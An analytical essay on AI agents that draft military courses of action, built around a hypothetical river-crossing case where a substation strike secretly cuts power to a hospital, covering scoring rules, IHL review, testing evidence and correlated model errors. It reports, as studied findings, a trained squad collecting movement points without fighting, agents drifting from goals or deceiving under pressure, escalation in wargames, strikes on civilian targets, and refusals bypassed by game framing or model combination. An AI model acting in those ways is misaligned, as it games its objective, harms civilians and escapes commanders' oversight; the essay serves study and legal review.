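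Corbett attributes this to the software settling too early on a path that was better than similar paths but far from the best one. The points table probably contributed. Without kills, the squad must have earned nearly all its points by moving towards the enemy. An episode lasts up to 5,000 steps, so if the squad makes a decision at every step, it can earn as much as 10 points that way, twice the bonus for destroying the enemy squad. Destroying the enemy presumably also ends the episode, after which the squad can't earn any more points for movement. Corbett had added those points to guide the squad towards the fight, but the squad seems to have learned to collect them without fighting.

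Park and colleagues describe a system that would compare options in a wargame, as a human staff does. It would simulate each friendly course of action against the enemy's most likely one and rank the results by probability of success, estimated damage and reliability. Civilian harm is not a named criterion, even though the terrain data includes the hospitals. The design is still a proposal, and they list validation in simulation as future work.

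### How the commander's feedback returns

With COA-GPT, the commander picks an option and asks for changes in ordinary language. Goecks and Waytowich used the same two requests each time to compare versions fairly. One was for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit. The other was to send only the scout to one of the bridges and split most of the remaining force between the enemy's two artillery units. The scores rose and varied less after these changes, but some of the improvement came from the people who wrote the requests, since both contain specific tactical advice.

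A commander can correct only what the plan shows. COA-GPT shows a map with arrows and a summary of the strategy. Park and colleagues want the system to explain more, including how it predicted each outcome and in which phase an option gained or lost its advantage. At the river, such an explanation would show that option C led because of its long delay and few casualties, but it would not show the hospital.

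Corbett proposes a different kind of feedback, which uses the leader's own plan as a training example. He considers one technique that imitates the leader and ignores the points table, but he prefers another that starts from the leader's plan and uses the points to improve on it. He has tested neither. The idea is attractive because a plan can contain knowledge its author never put into words, as when a sergeant routes a squad around a school without giving a reason. But the technique Corbett prefers would then look for a higher-scoring route, and if the table has no entry for schools, that route may go straight past the school.

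### The Pentagon's Agent Network

Much less is public about Agent Network, the system that US commanders are about to get. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, headed by Cameron Stanley, runs it with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. It names two companies, Palantir, whose technology underlies the department's Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents. It states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Lisbeth Perez of the technology news site MeriTalk reports that officials said the network would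 recommend courses of action and would first be used for military decision-making and predictive targeting.

The announcement does not explain how the agents rank options or choose which ones to show, and it gives no test results. It lists reducing collateral risk among the project's priorities, but does not specify whether expected civilian harm lowers an option's rank, rules the option out or is only displayed beside it. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could exploit a known ranking rule, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the network treats a commander's intent. The process described also starts from a development in the intelligence, whereas mission command starts from a purpose. If an agent offers options before the commander has stated an intent for that situation, it must be working from a standing objective that someone else wrote.

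The department may have trouble keeping track of its own agents. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network acknowledges that following the performance of every agent across the department is a major challenge. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026) repeats an unnamed Pentagon source's claim that personnel built more than 100,000 agents in the five weeks after one design tool became available.

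### A scoring rule for the river

Many planners fit one general form. The designer chooses several measures of a plan *p*, written g₁(p), g₂(p) and so on, and gives each a weight *w* for its importance. The score of the plan is

S(p) = w₁g₁(p) + w₂g₂(p) + … + wₙgₙ(p)

and the planner chooses the plan with the highest score among those that break no constraint. A weight sets a rate of exchange, so a plan can make up for doing badly on one measure by doing well on another. A constraint allows no such exchange, and a plan that breaks one is out, however high its score.

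*Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) applies both parts of this rule to a territorial board game. Players wrote their strategies in ordinary prose, for instance that holding the red region would give them a good base for defence. In one method, a language model reads the strategy and sets the weights on a list of goals. In another, it extracts constraints that rule out moves while a search program looks for a good plan. A commander could read weights and constraints like these before planning started, and object to them.

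A language model that writes plans directly, as COA-GPT's did, may never compute a score. The formula then describes only the model's choices. If a model consistently preferred more delay to fewer casualties, an observer could estimate weights that would produce that preference. But a small change in the wording of the intent could make the model rank the same options differently, so the estimate might not hold for long and planners' behavior has to be tested.

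At the river, suppose the staff chose this rule for illustration:

score = hours of delay − 0.5 × own casualties − civilian deaths

Under this rule, an hour of delay is worth two casualties in the brigade or one civilian death.

| Option | Delay | Own casualties × 0.5 | Civilian deaths, agent's estimate | Score | Score with all effects included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ambush | 12 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
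| B: bridge | 14 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| C: substation | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 | −21 |

Option C ranks first by a wide margin on the agent's estimates. With the true figure of 40 civilian deaths, it ranks last and the bridge becomes the best option. The arithmetic is correct both times, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

A planner can go wrong like this because the objective leaves out something the commander values, because the objective expresses a legal limit as a weight, or because the data lack a fact. The results may look the same to the commander, but each fault needs a different remedy.

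### When the objective leaves out a value

Suppose the staff had forgotten to include a term for civilian deaths in the objective. The scores would be 3 for the ambush, 11 for the bridge and 19 for the substation. Telling the agent about the hospital would not change them, so even with complete data it would still recommend the option that kills 40 people.

Human commanders leave things out as well. In a training example from Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, the commander judges options by tempo, risk, logistics, political considerations, the enemy's centres of gravity and potential friendly casualties. Civilian deaths are not on the list, unless they come under political considerations. This omission does little harm with a human staff, because officers know that civilians matter even if no one mentions them.

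Even the full rule for the river misses part of the commander's intent. The commander wanted the town's essential services to keep running, but the rule counts only deaths, so a week without running water does not lower a plan's score if nobody dies. The rule also gives credit for 20 hours of delay when the commander asked for 12. Capping the credit at 12 hours would correct that, but on the agent's estimates the substation would still rank first with 10 points, followed by the bridge with 5 and the ambush with 1.

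The simplest remedy is for the agent to restate the objective before it plans, as Sherman did for Grant, and to show every measure, weight and constraint. A commander who saw no line for essential services could then add one. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes a far more thorough remedy in *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter that shares its main title with the paper by Hepworth and colleagues. A commander would approve beforehand a document called an "advance control directive", which would govern an autonomous system while no human can intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse unwanted treatment, such as tube feeding, when they can no longer speak for themselves.

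Devitt suggests nine kinds of content, with the details left to each country:

- a description of the system, including its vulnerabilities;
- assurances about the operating context, such as terrain and weather;
- the types of mission it may carry out, and their limits;
- legal obligations and other rules of governance;
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for what, including the manufacturer;
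- safety procedures;
- plans for recovering a damaged machine;
- records for review afterwards.

The commander would write the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They would rehearse the system's decisions in simulation, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones so that a person could follow them. Devitt also takes a classic list of eight command functions, from collecting information to monitoring execution, and divides each between the people who plan in advance and the machine that acts later. For example, people would assess the situation in simulated scenarios, and the machine would compare what its sensors detect with those scenarios.

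Devitt designed the directive for autonomous systems out of contact with their commanders, but most of it would suit a planning agent too. A commander could use the section on goals and values to record how much essential services matter. Mission orders to people leave room for interpretation, whereas Devitt expects directives to spell out many more options and authorise decisions for a wide range of situations. They would therefore lack the brevity that makes mission command fast, although a brigade could prepare much of the text in peacetime and reuse it.

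This approach is limited because nobody can foresee everything. Devitt admits there is plenty of evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and patients cannot discuss every possibility in enough depth. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that a machine can be restricted to a small set of functions that people can plan for properly. This is convincing for a robot searching a collapsed mine, one of Devitt's examples, but less so for a planner whose purpose is to find options that nobody has thought of.

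### When a legal limit becomes a weight

Now suppose that the agent's data include all 40 deaths and the objective counts them, but the staff gives each civilian death a weight of 0.2 instead of 1. The substation scores 11, the bridge 10.2 and the ambush 2.6. The planner therefore recommends attacking the substation, which this case assumes to be clearly excessive, even though no facts are missing. A high weight does not remove the problem. At the original weight of 1, the substation would outscore the bridge again if destroying it delayed the enemy for 50 hours.

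Armies had this difficulty long before AI. Staffs often compare options in a decision matrix, ranking them on each criterion, multiplying the ranks by weights and recommending the option with the lowest total. In an example from the Army Chemical Review (2016), two options tie when the criteria count equally. Doubling the weight of the most important criterion breaks the tie in favour of one option, but the other wins if the least important criterion is doubled instead, so a badly chosen weight produces the wrong recommendation.

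Ranks also hide how large the differences are. At the river, with the true figures, the substation ranks first for delay, first for own casualties and last for civilian deaths. Its total of 5 is the lowest, against 6 for the bridge and 7 for the ambush, so the matrix selects it. Doubling the weight on civilian deaths only produces a three-way tie at 8, because the method treats the step from 4 deaths to 40 like the step from 2 to 4. A human staff would presumably notice the 40 and ignore the matrix, but nobody can do that if the planner passes only the ranking to the next piece of software.

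The remedy is to make the legal limit a constraint that the planner applies before it scores any option. This works fairly well for distinction, since a planner can exclude protected buildings from its list of targets. Protecting the hospital this way is harder. Option C's explosives would go off at the substation, so a rule against striking the hospital would still allow that option.

Proportionality is even harder to state, because the law sets no number. Devitt mentions "0% harms to civilians" as an example of a constraint that a commander might give to an AI system. At the river, it would rule out all three options, including the ambush, which may well be lawful. A cap of ten expected deaths would allow all three options on the agent's estimates but exclude the substation on the true ones. But as a general rule, ten is far too many for a trivial target and might be too few for a vital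 one. Planners could also start to treat the cap as an allowance. Proportionality does compare harm with military advantage, as a weight would, but it requires a judgement about the particular attack that no fixed rate between hours and lives can replace.

It is therefore better for the agent to set out the expected harm and advantage of each option, and for a person with legal advice to exclude the disproportionate ones before anyone sees the scores. This review takes time, which reduces the benefit of getting options within seconds. It also depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. A lawyer who read that option C would probably kill one civilian and delay an enemy battalion for 20 hours would have little reason to object.

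### When the data lack a fact

This failure occurred at the river, where option C appeared to spare civilians and keep essential services running because the link from the substation to the hospital and the waterworks was missing.

No wording of the intent would have supplied the link. The commander could have written "do not cut the power to any hospital", and the agent would have checked its data and found that option C complied. Raising the weight on civilian deaths would have made things worse by widening the lead of the substation, the option that kills the most civilians. At a weight of 10, the agent's estimates give the substation 9 points, the ambush −17 and the bridge −29.

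Better data would help, such as maps of what each power station, pump and bridge serves, but the data will always have gaps, particularly in enemy territory and in a war that keeps damaging and rerouting the networks. Designers can at least stop an agent from treating missing data as zero deaths. If the data do not show what the substation supplies, the agent should report the civilian deaths as unknown, or as a range, and ask for the missing information.

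The staff can also calculate how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the recommendation. Option C ranks above the bridge until its estimated civilian deaths exceed 12. The agent's estimate is 1, so the staff can ask an engineer whether anything connected to the substation could push the number past 12, which is easier to answer than a general request to check the plan. But an engineer who doesn't know about the hospital may find a twelvefold error implausible and accept the estimate.

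Asking the agent how confident it is would probably not help. Devitt points out that an image classifier's 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck measures how well the image fits the model, and the object may still be a cardboard cut-out. An agent could be just as confident that one civilian would die, because its data contain no evidence to the contrary.

An advance control directive has a similar weakness. Under Devitt's scheme, the machine compares what it observes with the directive's baseline data, so it could detect that a bridge has collapsed since the planning. If the baseline also omits the power lines, the machine has no difference to detect. Devitt insists that commanders need all the relevant facts before they approve a directive, and compares this to a patient's informed consent, which misleading or insufficient information can invalidate. The directive can require the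 staff to find out what each target supplies and name the officer who must do it, but that officer still has to trace the lines from the substation before the commander approves the attack.

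## Testing an AI planner before relying on it

A staff officer can trace the power lines for a single attack, but a commander who plans to use an agent every day needs to know how often its plans are workable, how often they keep to the intent, how often they would break the law, and whether those rates hold when the situation changes. The published evidence is fairly good on whether plans are workable but thin on the other questions.

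### How often the plans are workable

The US Air Force compares human and machine planners in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams build planning tools at short notice, and then the tools and military personnel work on simulated problems, such as choosing which aircraft and weapons to send against a set of targets. The Air Force ran three of these experiments in 2025.

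| Experiment | Speed | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | AI about 7 times as fast as people | AI made no more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2 | People: 3 plans in about 16 minutes. AI: 10 plans in about 8 seconds | AI about as accurate as people, with some unworkable plans |
| DASH-3 | People: about 19 minutes. AI: under a minute | People: 48% viable. Best AI tool: 97% viable |

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude describes the errors in DASH-2 as subtle ones, such as failing to account for the right kind of sensor in certain weather. He attributes them to the teams having two weeks to write the software. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations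 from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 70% validity, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, and finding subtle errors among them takes an expert.

In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's account of DASH-3, Henley reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gives several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training, put them under stress and gave them an hour. Most of these people knew air operations, but one problem was to protect a drifting Navy ship. Both sides received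 about 20 pages of background, from the commander's intent to missile statistics, and people often forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all its data beforehand. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The best tool scored 97%, using carefully prepared data and compared with people doing unfamiliar work. Neither account includes the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind the percentages. The result still matters because tired people do face unfamiliar problems in war. But a plan can be "viable and tactically valid" and still be unlawful, and Option C at the river would probably have passed that test.

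AI planners did less well in staff wargames, though this evidence is much weaker. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team used Donovan, Scale AI's planning system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Donovan's first plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team did not notice until half an hour into the game. In another exercise that month, students and software worked on the American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the software mentioned Taiwan, which was also absent from the exercise papers.

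Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, yet they conclude that language models cannot, by design, reason about unprecedented situations. That conclusion goes too far, because the students also missed Taiwan and GPT-4o is far behind current models. The omission still resembles the one at the river.

### How often they keep to the intent

A plan can be workable and still not meet the commander's intent. The published DASH percentages do not separate plans that did not meet the intent from plans that failed for other reasons, so the most useful evidence comes from general-purpose agents outside the armed forces.

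Richard and colleagues summarise several such studies. In some, agents gradually drifted from their assigned goals, for instance when they had to keep track of a lot of text. In others, many leading models broke the rules of a task or used deception when researchers put them under pressure. An agent given a mission order might do the same, and the breach could be hard to spot because such an order prescribes so little of the method.

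Newer models were not reliably safer, so a good result for one model may not hold for its replacement. A high success rate can also be misleading, because some agents did well overall but adapted slowly or badly when the user changed the objective partway through, as commanders often do. These findings come from outside command and control, and testers have no standard measure of drift yet, so a commander cannot look up a drift rate for a planning agent.

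A plan can also go beyond the commander's intent by escalating. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight simulated nations, and all five models tended to escalate, in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons. Shrivastava and colleagues found the same year that models responded inconsistently to the same military crisis. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones show some of the same behavior. In the simulated nuclear crises that Kenneth Payne reports in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), all the models threatened nuclear action, though they differed markedly in whether they carried it out. All-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it in two games, both times because the simulation's random accidents raised the model's choice to that level.

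None of Payne's models chose even a symbolic concession when losing. If planning agents share that tendency, a commander might never see an option that gives up ground, although withdrawal is sometimes the best way to delay an enemy. Simulating a head of state is very different from doing a brigade staff's work, so testers should check for the tendency rather than assume it.

### How often they would break the law

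There are few direct tests of whether AI-made plans comply with IHL, though nuclear decisions now have their own benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Shoker and Dorsey (2026) point out in *Testing the Limits* that AI companies leave international law and military decision support out of the tests that determine whether a model is safe enough to sell. Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht University.

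The easiest test is whether a model refuses an openly unlawful request. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment with eight models and 322 such requests, including some for advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the time. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) uses 519 prompts based on the American law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations, and measures both correct answers and refusals.

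Such tests would not have caught option C, which looks like an ordinary attack on a military objective. Refusals also depend on how the question is framed. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of nine models declined to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Planning software presents every decision as a planning problem, so how often an agent refuses direct questions may be a poor guide to what it does when used in that software.

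Two studies come closer to real planning. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 with each of three now-superseded models. In each simulation, one model controlled six nations for 14 turns and could choose three actions per nation per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included purely civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Gemini 2.5 struck at least one of these targets in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7%.

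These figures look worse than they would for a single plan, because each simulation allowed up to 252 choices. Llama 3.1's average of 3.47 civilian strikes was about 1.4% of them. But nobody should bomb a refugee camp, and these targets were plainly labeled. The models attacked dual-use targets such as bridges and power facilities far more often, about 15 to 17 times per simulation. To compare the harm, Drinkall used three historical attacks to assign each kind of target a fixed number of civilian deaths, with 5 for a bridge and 10 for a power facility. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it treats a substation that supplies a hospital the same as one that does not.

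*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. Nine models drafted a course of action for each of 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Experts in military law wrote checklists, which three language models used to mark the plans. The score is the share of the scenarios' legal constraints that the plans respected.

| Models | Compliance with IHL |
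|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6% to 82.2% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31.0% to 38.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. Models that named the relevant constraints tended to follow them, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to identify that a rule applied. Letting models reason at length before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. Small models lost most of their compliance when compressed to run on weaker hardware, with one falling from 31.0% to 7.5%. This loss matters for units that cannot rely on a link to a data centre.

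Small gaps in this table mean little, because all three judges were also among the models under test, and their verdicts matched those of human experts between 85% and 93% of the time in a check on 27 scenarios. Even so, a score of 92% is poor for a planner that a brigade might use several times a day. The models also received complete information in this part of the test, so a model could have scored 100% and still have recommended the substation.

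The US military has a project aimed at this kind of gap. According to Shoker and Dorsey, its centre for protecting civilians says it developed a "civilian environment layer" for the Maven Smart System, along with an AI assistant that cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an army exercise. They object that nobody has independently verified the claim and that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate. The centre shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025.

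### Whether the results hold when the situation changes

Li and colleagues also varied the conditions and scored the quality of the plans from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities. It scored 0.95 when the two sides were roughly equal and 0.76 when one outnumbered the other by more than three to one. Testing an agent only in open country would therefore overstate how well it will plan for a city.

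When the researchers deleted 20% of the sentences in each scenario, the same model's average fell from 0.84 to 0.82. It scored 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. Past that point, the models often just compared troop numbers if those were still there. They did not become more cautious or ask for clarification. Contradictory reports hurt performance more than missing ones. With 40% of the information in conflict, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.48, and the models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other.

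The small drop at 20% is less reassuring for the river case than it looks, because marks for quality depended on target selection, allocation of forces, timing and the survival of friendly troops. Like the points in the COA-GPT and AGAMOTTO tests, they did not account for harm to civilians. A plan could therefore keep nearly all its marks even if losing a single sentence had made it unlawful.

The Air Force has started to change conditions during its own experiments. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, by Henley, describes a later DASH experiment in which the rules of engagement changed in real time. This is a good thing to test, but the account doesn't report how many plans were viable or how many broke the new rules.

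Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 documented testing practices, note that testers usually treat a result as valid until someone modifies the system. But an agent with a memory modifies itself, even if its surroundings do not change. In one of their examples, an agent keeps the operational picture from one watch to the next and mixes its own inferences with what it has observed. The relieving officer cannot tell which is which, and the software still has the version number that passed the test. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the tested agent, giving it some of the live agent's inputs and checking how much the two now differ. They would also give test evidence an expiry date and make a named person responsible for whatever uncertainty remains.

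Agents that are safe on their own can also become unsafe when combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, although each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. They acknowledge that most of their case comes from reasoning about how agents work, not from trials in command and control. Their case is still a good reason to test the planner as the brigade will use it, with its data, its memory and any other agents it hands work to.

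### What a clean record proves

Suppose the brigade gives its agent 300 varied problems and lawyers find no unlawful plan. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the planner's failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 trials without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Because this is below 5%, the brigade can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, but a rate only slightly below 1% remains possible. When a large number of trials produces no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence level.

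| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 1% of an agent's plans were unlawful and it wrote ten plans a day, it would produce an unlawful plan about every ten days. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how many of the unlawful plans somebody catches.

The calculation holds only for situations like those in the test. Perhaps just three of the 300 problems involved a target with an important connection missing from the data. The brigade would then have only three trials without a failure that resemble the situation at the river. The true failure rate there could be as high as 63%, and testing more desert ambushes would not lower that figure.

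Marking the results of 300 runs takes far more work than running the agent. Each scenario in *WARBENCH* took three to five hours to verify and annotate, so 300 to the same standard would take 900 to 1,500 hours of skilled work. The brigade could reuse the scenarios when a new model arrived, but somebody would have to mark the new plans in time to meet the Pentagon's 30-day target.

*IFPV* (2026), which proposes checking plans in detailed simulations, warns that having another language model grade a plan may only measure whether the plan sounds plausible. In *WARBENCH*, giving the model judges the experts' checklists raised their average agreement with the human experts from 71% to 89%.

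### Why copies of one model fail together

If three captains each had a 10% chance of overlooking the hospital, and their mistakes were independent, all three would overlook it in 1 of every 1,000 cases. If three copies of one agent each had the same 10% chance but always made the same mistakes, all three would overlook it in 100 of every 1,000. Copies have the same training and internal settings, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the others. Captains' mistakes are less likely to coincide because they have served in different places and worry about different things.

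Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the effect with small language models that bet on the answers to quiz questions. They used a standard formula for how many independent forecasters a group of *N* is worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the members' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. For copies of one model it was about 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies barely helps, because at that correlation the formula never exceeds 1.43. The group of ten answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, while a single copy answered 70.2% correctly.

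Part of the cause seems to be the training stage that teaches a model which answers people prefer. In one model, the correlation rose from 0.56 before this stage to 0.80 after it. The questions had only two possible answers and drew on common misconceptions, which may have exaggerated the effect. The exact numbers therefore probably would not carry over to military planning.

Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. Across four model families, Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlapped more among larger models and among models from the same company. In programming, *Builder, Defender, Breaker*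 (2026) cites a study of twelve models in which a majority vote among five gained less than half the reliability that independent errors would have allowed. It also argues that a model tends to miss the same faults when it checks work as when it produces it, which is a reason not to have the planning agent's own model review its plans.

If ten brigades used copies of the same agent, all ten headquarters could make exactly the same error on the same morning. People seldom do that, though they also make mistakes in common. Armies train officers in one doctrine, and the War College students all left out Taiwan.

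A clean test record is also weaker evidence when failures are correlated. If the brigade reached its 300 trials by running 30 scenarios ten times each, and failures within a scenario were as closely correlated as those quiz answers, the trials would provide about as much evidence as 41 independent ones. The failure rate could then be as high as about 7%. The brigade would have learned nearly as much by running each scenario once.

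At the river, even unrelated planners would have recommended the substation if they all used the same data, so an independent check there requires a separate source of information.

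## Reviewing and approving an AI-designed course of action

Before the brigade attacked the substation, somebody should have found out what it supplied. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places that duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". With a human staff, it is usually clear who these people are, but an AI agent produced Option C, so no person planned it in the ordinary way.

### Who plans when a machine designs the option

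Article 57 covers the commander because approving option C is deciding upon an attack, wherever the option came from. It probably also covers the staff officers who chose the agent's data, set its scoring rule and presented its options to the commander, because they shaped this attack even though they did not think of it. An engineer at the company that built the agent is in a different position because they knew nothing about the river or the substation.

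The agent itself cannot owe the duty. In a passage on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* states that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not on weapons, because an inanimate object could not assume an obligation. Spadaro quotes a similar argument from the lawyer Marco Sassòli, that a weapon is an object and only a human being can have legal obligations. This is at least as true of planning software.

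The duties therefore stay the same when software does part of the planning. Whoever adopts the option must do the checks a human planner would have done, or make sure somebody else has. This may seem a lot to ask of a commander who could not have produced the plan. Some states had a similar worry about junior officers. Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982 on the condition that these duties would bind only commanders at battalion level and above, and dropped the condition in 2005.

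The soldiers who carry out the plan also have a part in reviewing it. Under Article 57, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A sergeant who reaches the substation and finds a feeder line labelled "hospital" should stop and report it.

### What a reasonable commander verifies

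The duty is to do what is feasible. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it took "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances of the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. For proportionality, the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges in *Galić* (2003) asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. The commander does not need to be certain under either test. If the enemy were an hour from the river, a call to the brigade's engineer might be enough, but with a day to spare the commander could send a drone along the power lines. An agent that saves the staff several hours of planning makes more checking feasible, unless the brigade uses those hours to attack sooner.

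No commander can check everything personally, and the law allows reliance on other people's reports. How much reliance is reasonable depends on what the commander knows about the source. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) advises armed forces to balance their enthusiasm for these systems against an understanding of what the systems can and cannot do. If tests had shown that the agent often missed connections between utilities, a commander who accepted its estimate of one death without question would struggle to call that reasonable. The lack of any such tests would also be a weak defence.

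Lawyers disagree about how remote an effect the commander has to consider. The *Law of War Manual* has an example close to the river case. If an attacker expects that destroying a power plant will kill civilians very soon afterwards, because a connected hospital loses power, those deaths count. Remote harms do not, such as the jobs lost when an attack destroys a tank factory. Deaths from dirty water some weeks after the waterworks stopped would fall in between. Many lawyers outside the United States would count any reasonably foreseeable death. Suppose 15 of the 40 deaths happened at the hospital in the first days and 25 came later from the water. Under a strict reading of the manual, only the 15 might count, which is still far more than the four deaths expected at the bridge.

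A commander who skips these checks breaks IHL but does not commit an international crime by that alone. Article 85 of the Protocol, which lists the breaches that states must treat as war crimes, covers launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Neither Article 85 nor the Rome Statute lists failing to verify a target. A prosecutor can use the failure as evidence of another crime, but the approving commander's guilt depends largely on knowledge and intent. Even if no crime was committed, the army can discipline the people involved and the state may owe compensation. After an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military found that its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. It disciplined 16 of them but did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody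 had meant to hit a hospital.

### The review in order

A review that meets these duties could have five steps, ordered so that each gives the reviewer something to look for in the next.

1. *Check the option against the intent.* The reviewer takes each part of the commander's intent and asks which part of the plan achieves it. Option C has a clear answer for the delay and for the brigade's own losses. For essential services it has only the absence of any reported damage. This does not reveal the hospital, but it should make the reviewer suspicious of a plan to destroy a piece of the electricity system.

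2. *Check the facts on which the option depends.* For each important fact, the reviewer asks where it came from, how old it is and whether a second source confirms it. The first fact to check is the substation's military use. In *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, Schmitt (2026) stresses that civilian infrastructure has to meet the test for a military objective, so the reviewer needs to know what the enemy is using the power for. The next is the estimate of one civilian death. A careful reviewer would find that it rests on the number of people likely to be at the site, and that the data contain no list of the substation's customers. At this point the reviewer knows that something is missing.

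3. *Trace the indirect effects on civilians.* The reviewer works outwards from the target: what it supplies, what depends on that supply, how long the backup lasts and who is harmed when it runs out. This is where the brigade could have found the link to the hospital. The information has to come from outside the agent's data, for instance from an engineer, the utility's own maps, aerial photographs of the lines or people who have lived in the town. Checking one substation in this way might take an hour or two. Somebody would then correct the estimate to 40 deaths.

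4. *Compare the rejected options.* Article 57 requires a choice between targets that offer a similar advantage, so the reviewer has to know why the bridge lost. The bridge gives 14 hours of delay, two more than the commander asked for. Its estimate of four deaths is also easier to trust, since it mostly depends on who is on or near the bridge, while the estimate for the substation depends on a whole network. The reviewer should ask too for options that the agent discarded before anyone saw them, and for milder versions of the ones it kept. The brigade might be able to disable only the line that feeds the enemy.

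5. *Record the reasons.* The commander writes down why this option won, which facts the decision relied on, who checked them and what nobody could find out. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want armies to require such accounts, which they call "narrative audits". An inquiry would find the record useful later, but it may do more good beforehand. A commander who has to write "nobody has established what the substation supplies" may well pick up the telephone. That benefit disappears if the agent drafts the text and the commander only signs it.

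### Automation bias

Reviewers can formally complete all five steps and still accept whatever the agent recommends. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's advice even when good evidence shows that the advice is wrong. It can lead people to act on a false recommendation or to overlook a problem because the machine did not report it.

Linda Skitka and colleagues measured both errors in 1999 with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without an aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, the students using it took that action about 65% of the time. The first result is closer to what happened at the river, where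 the agent gave no warning about the hospital.

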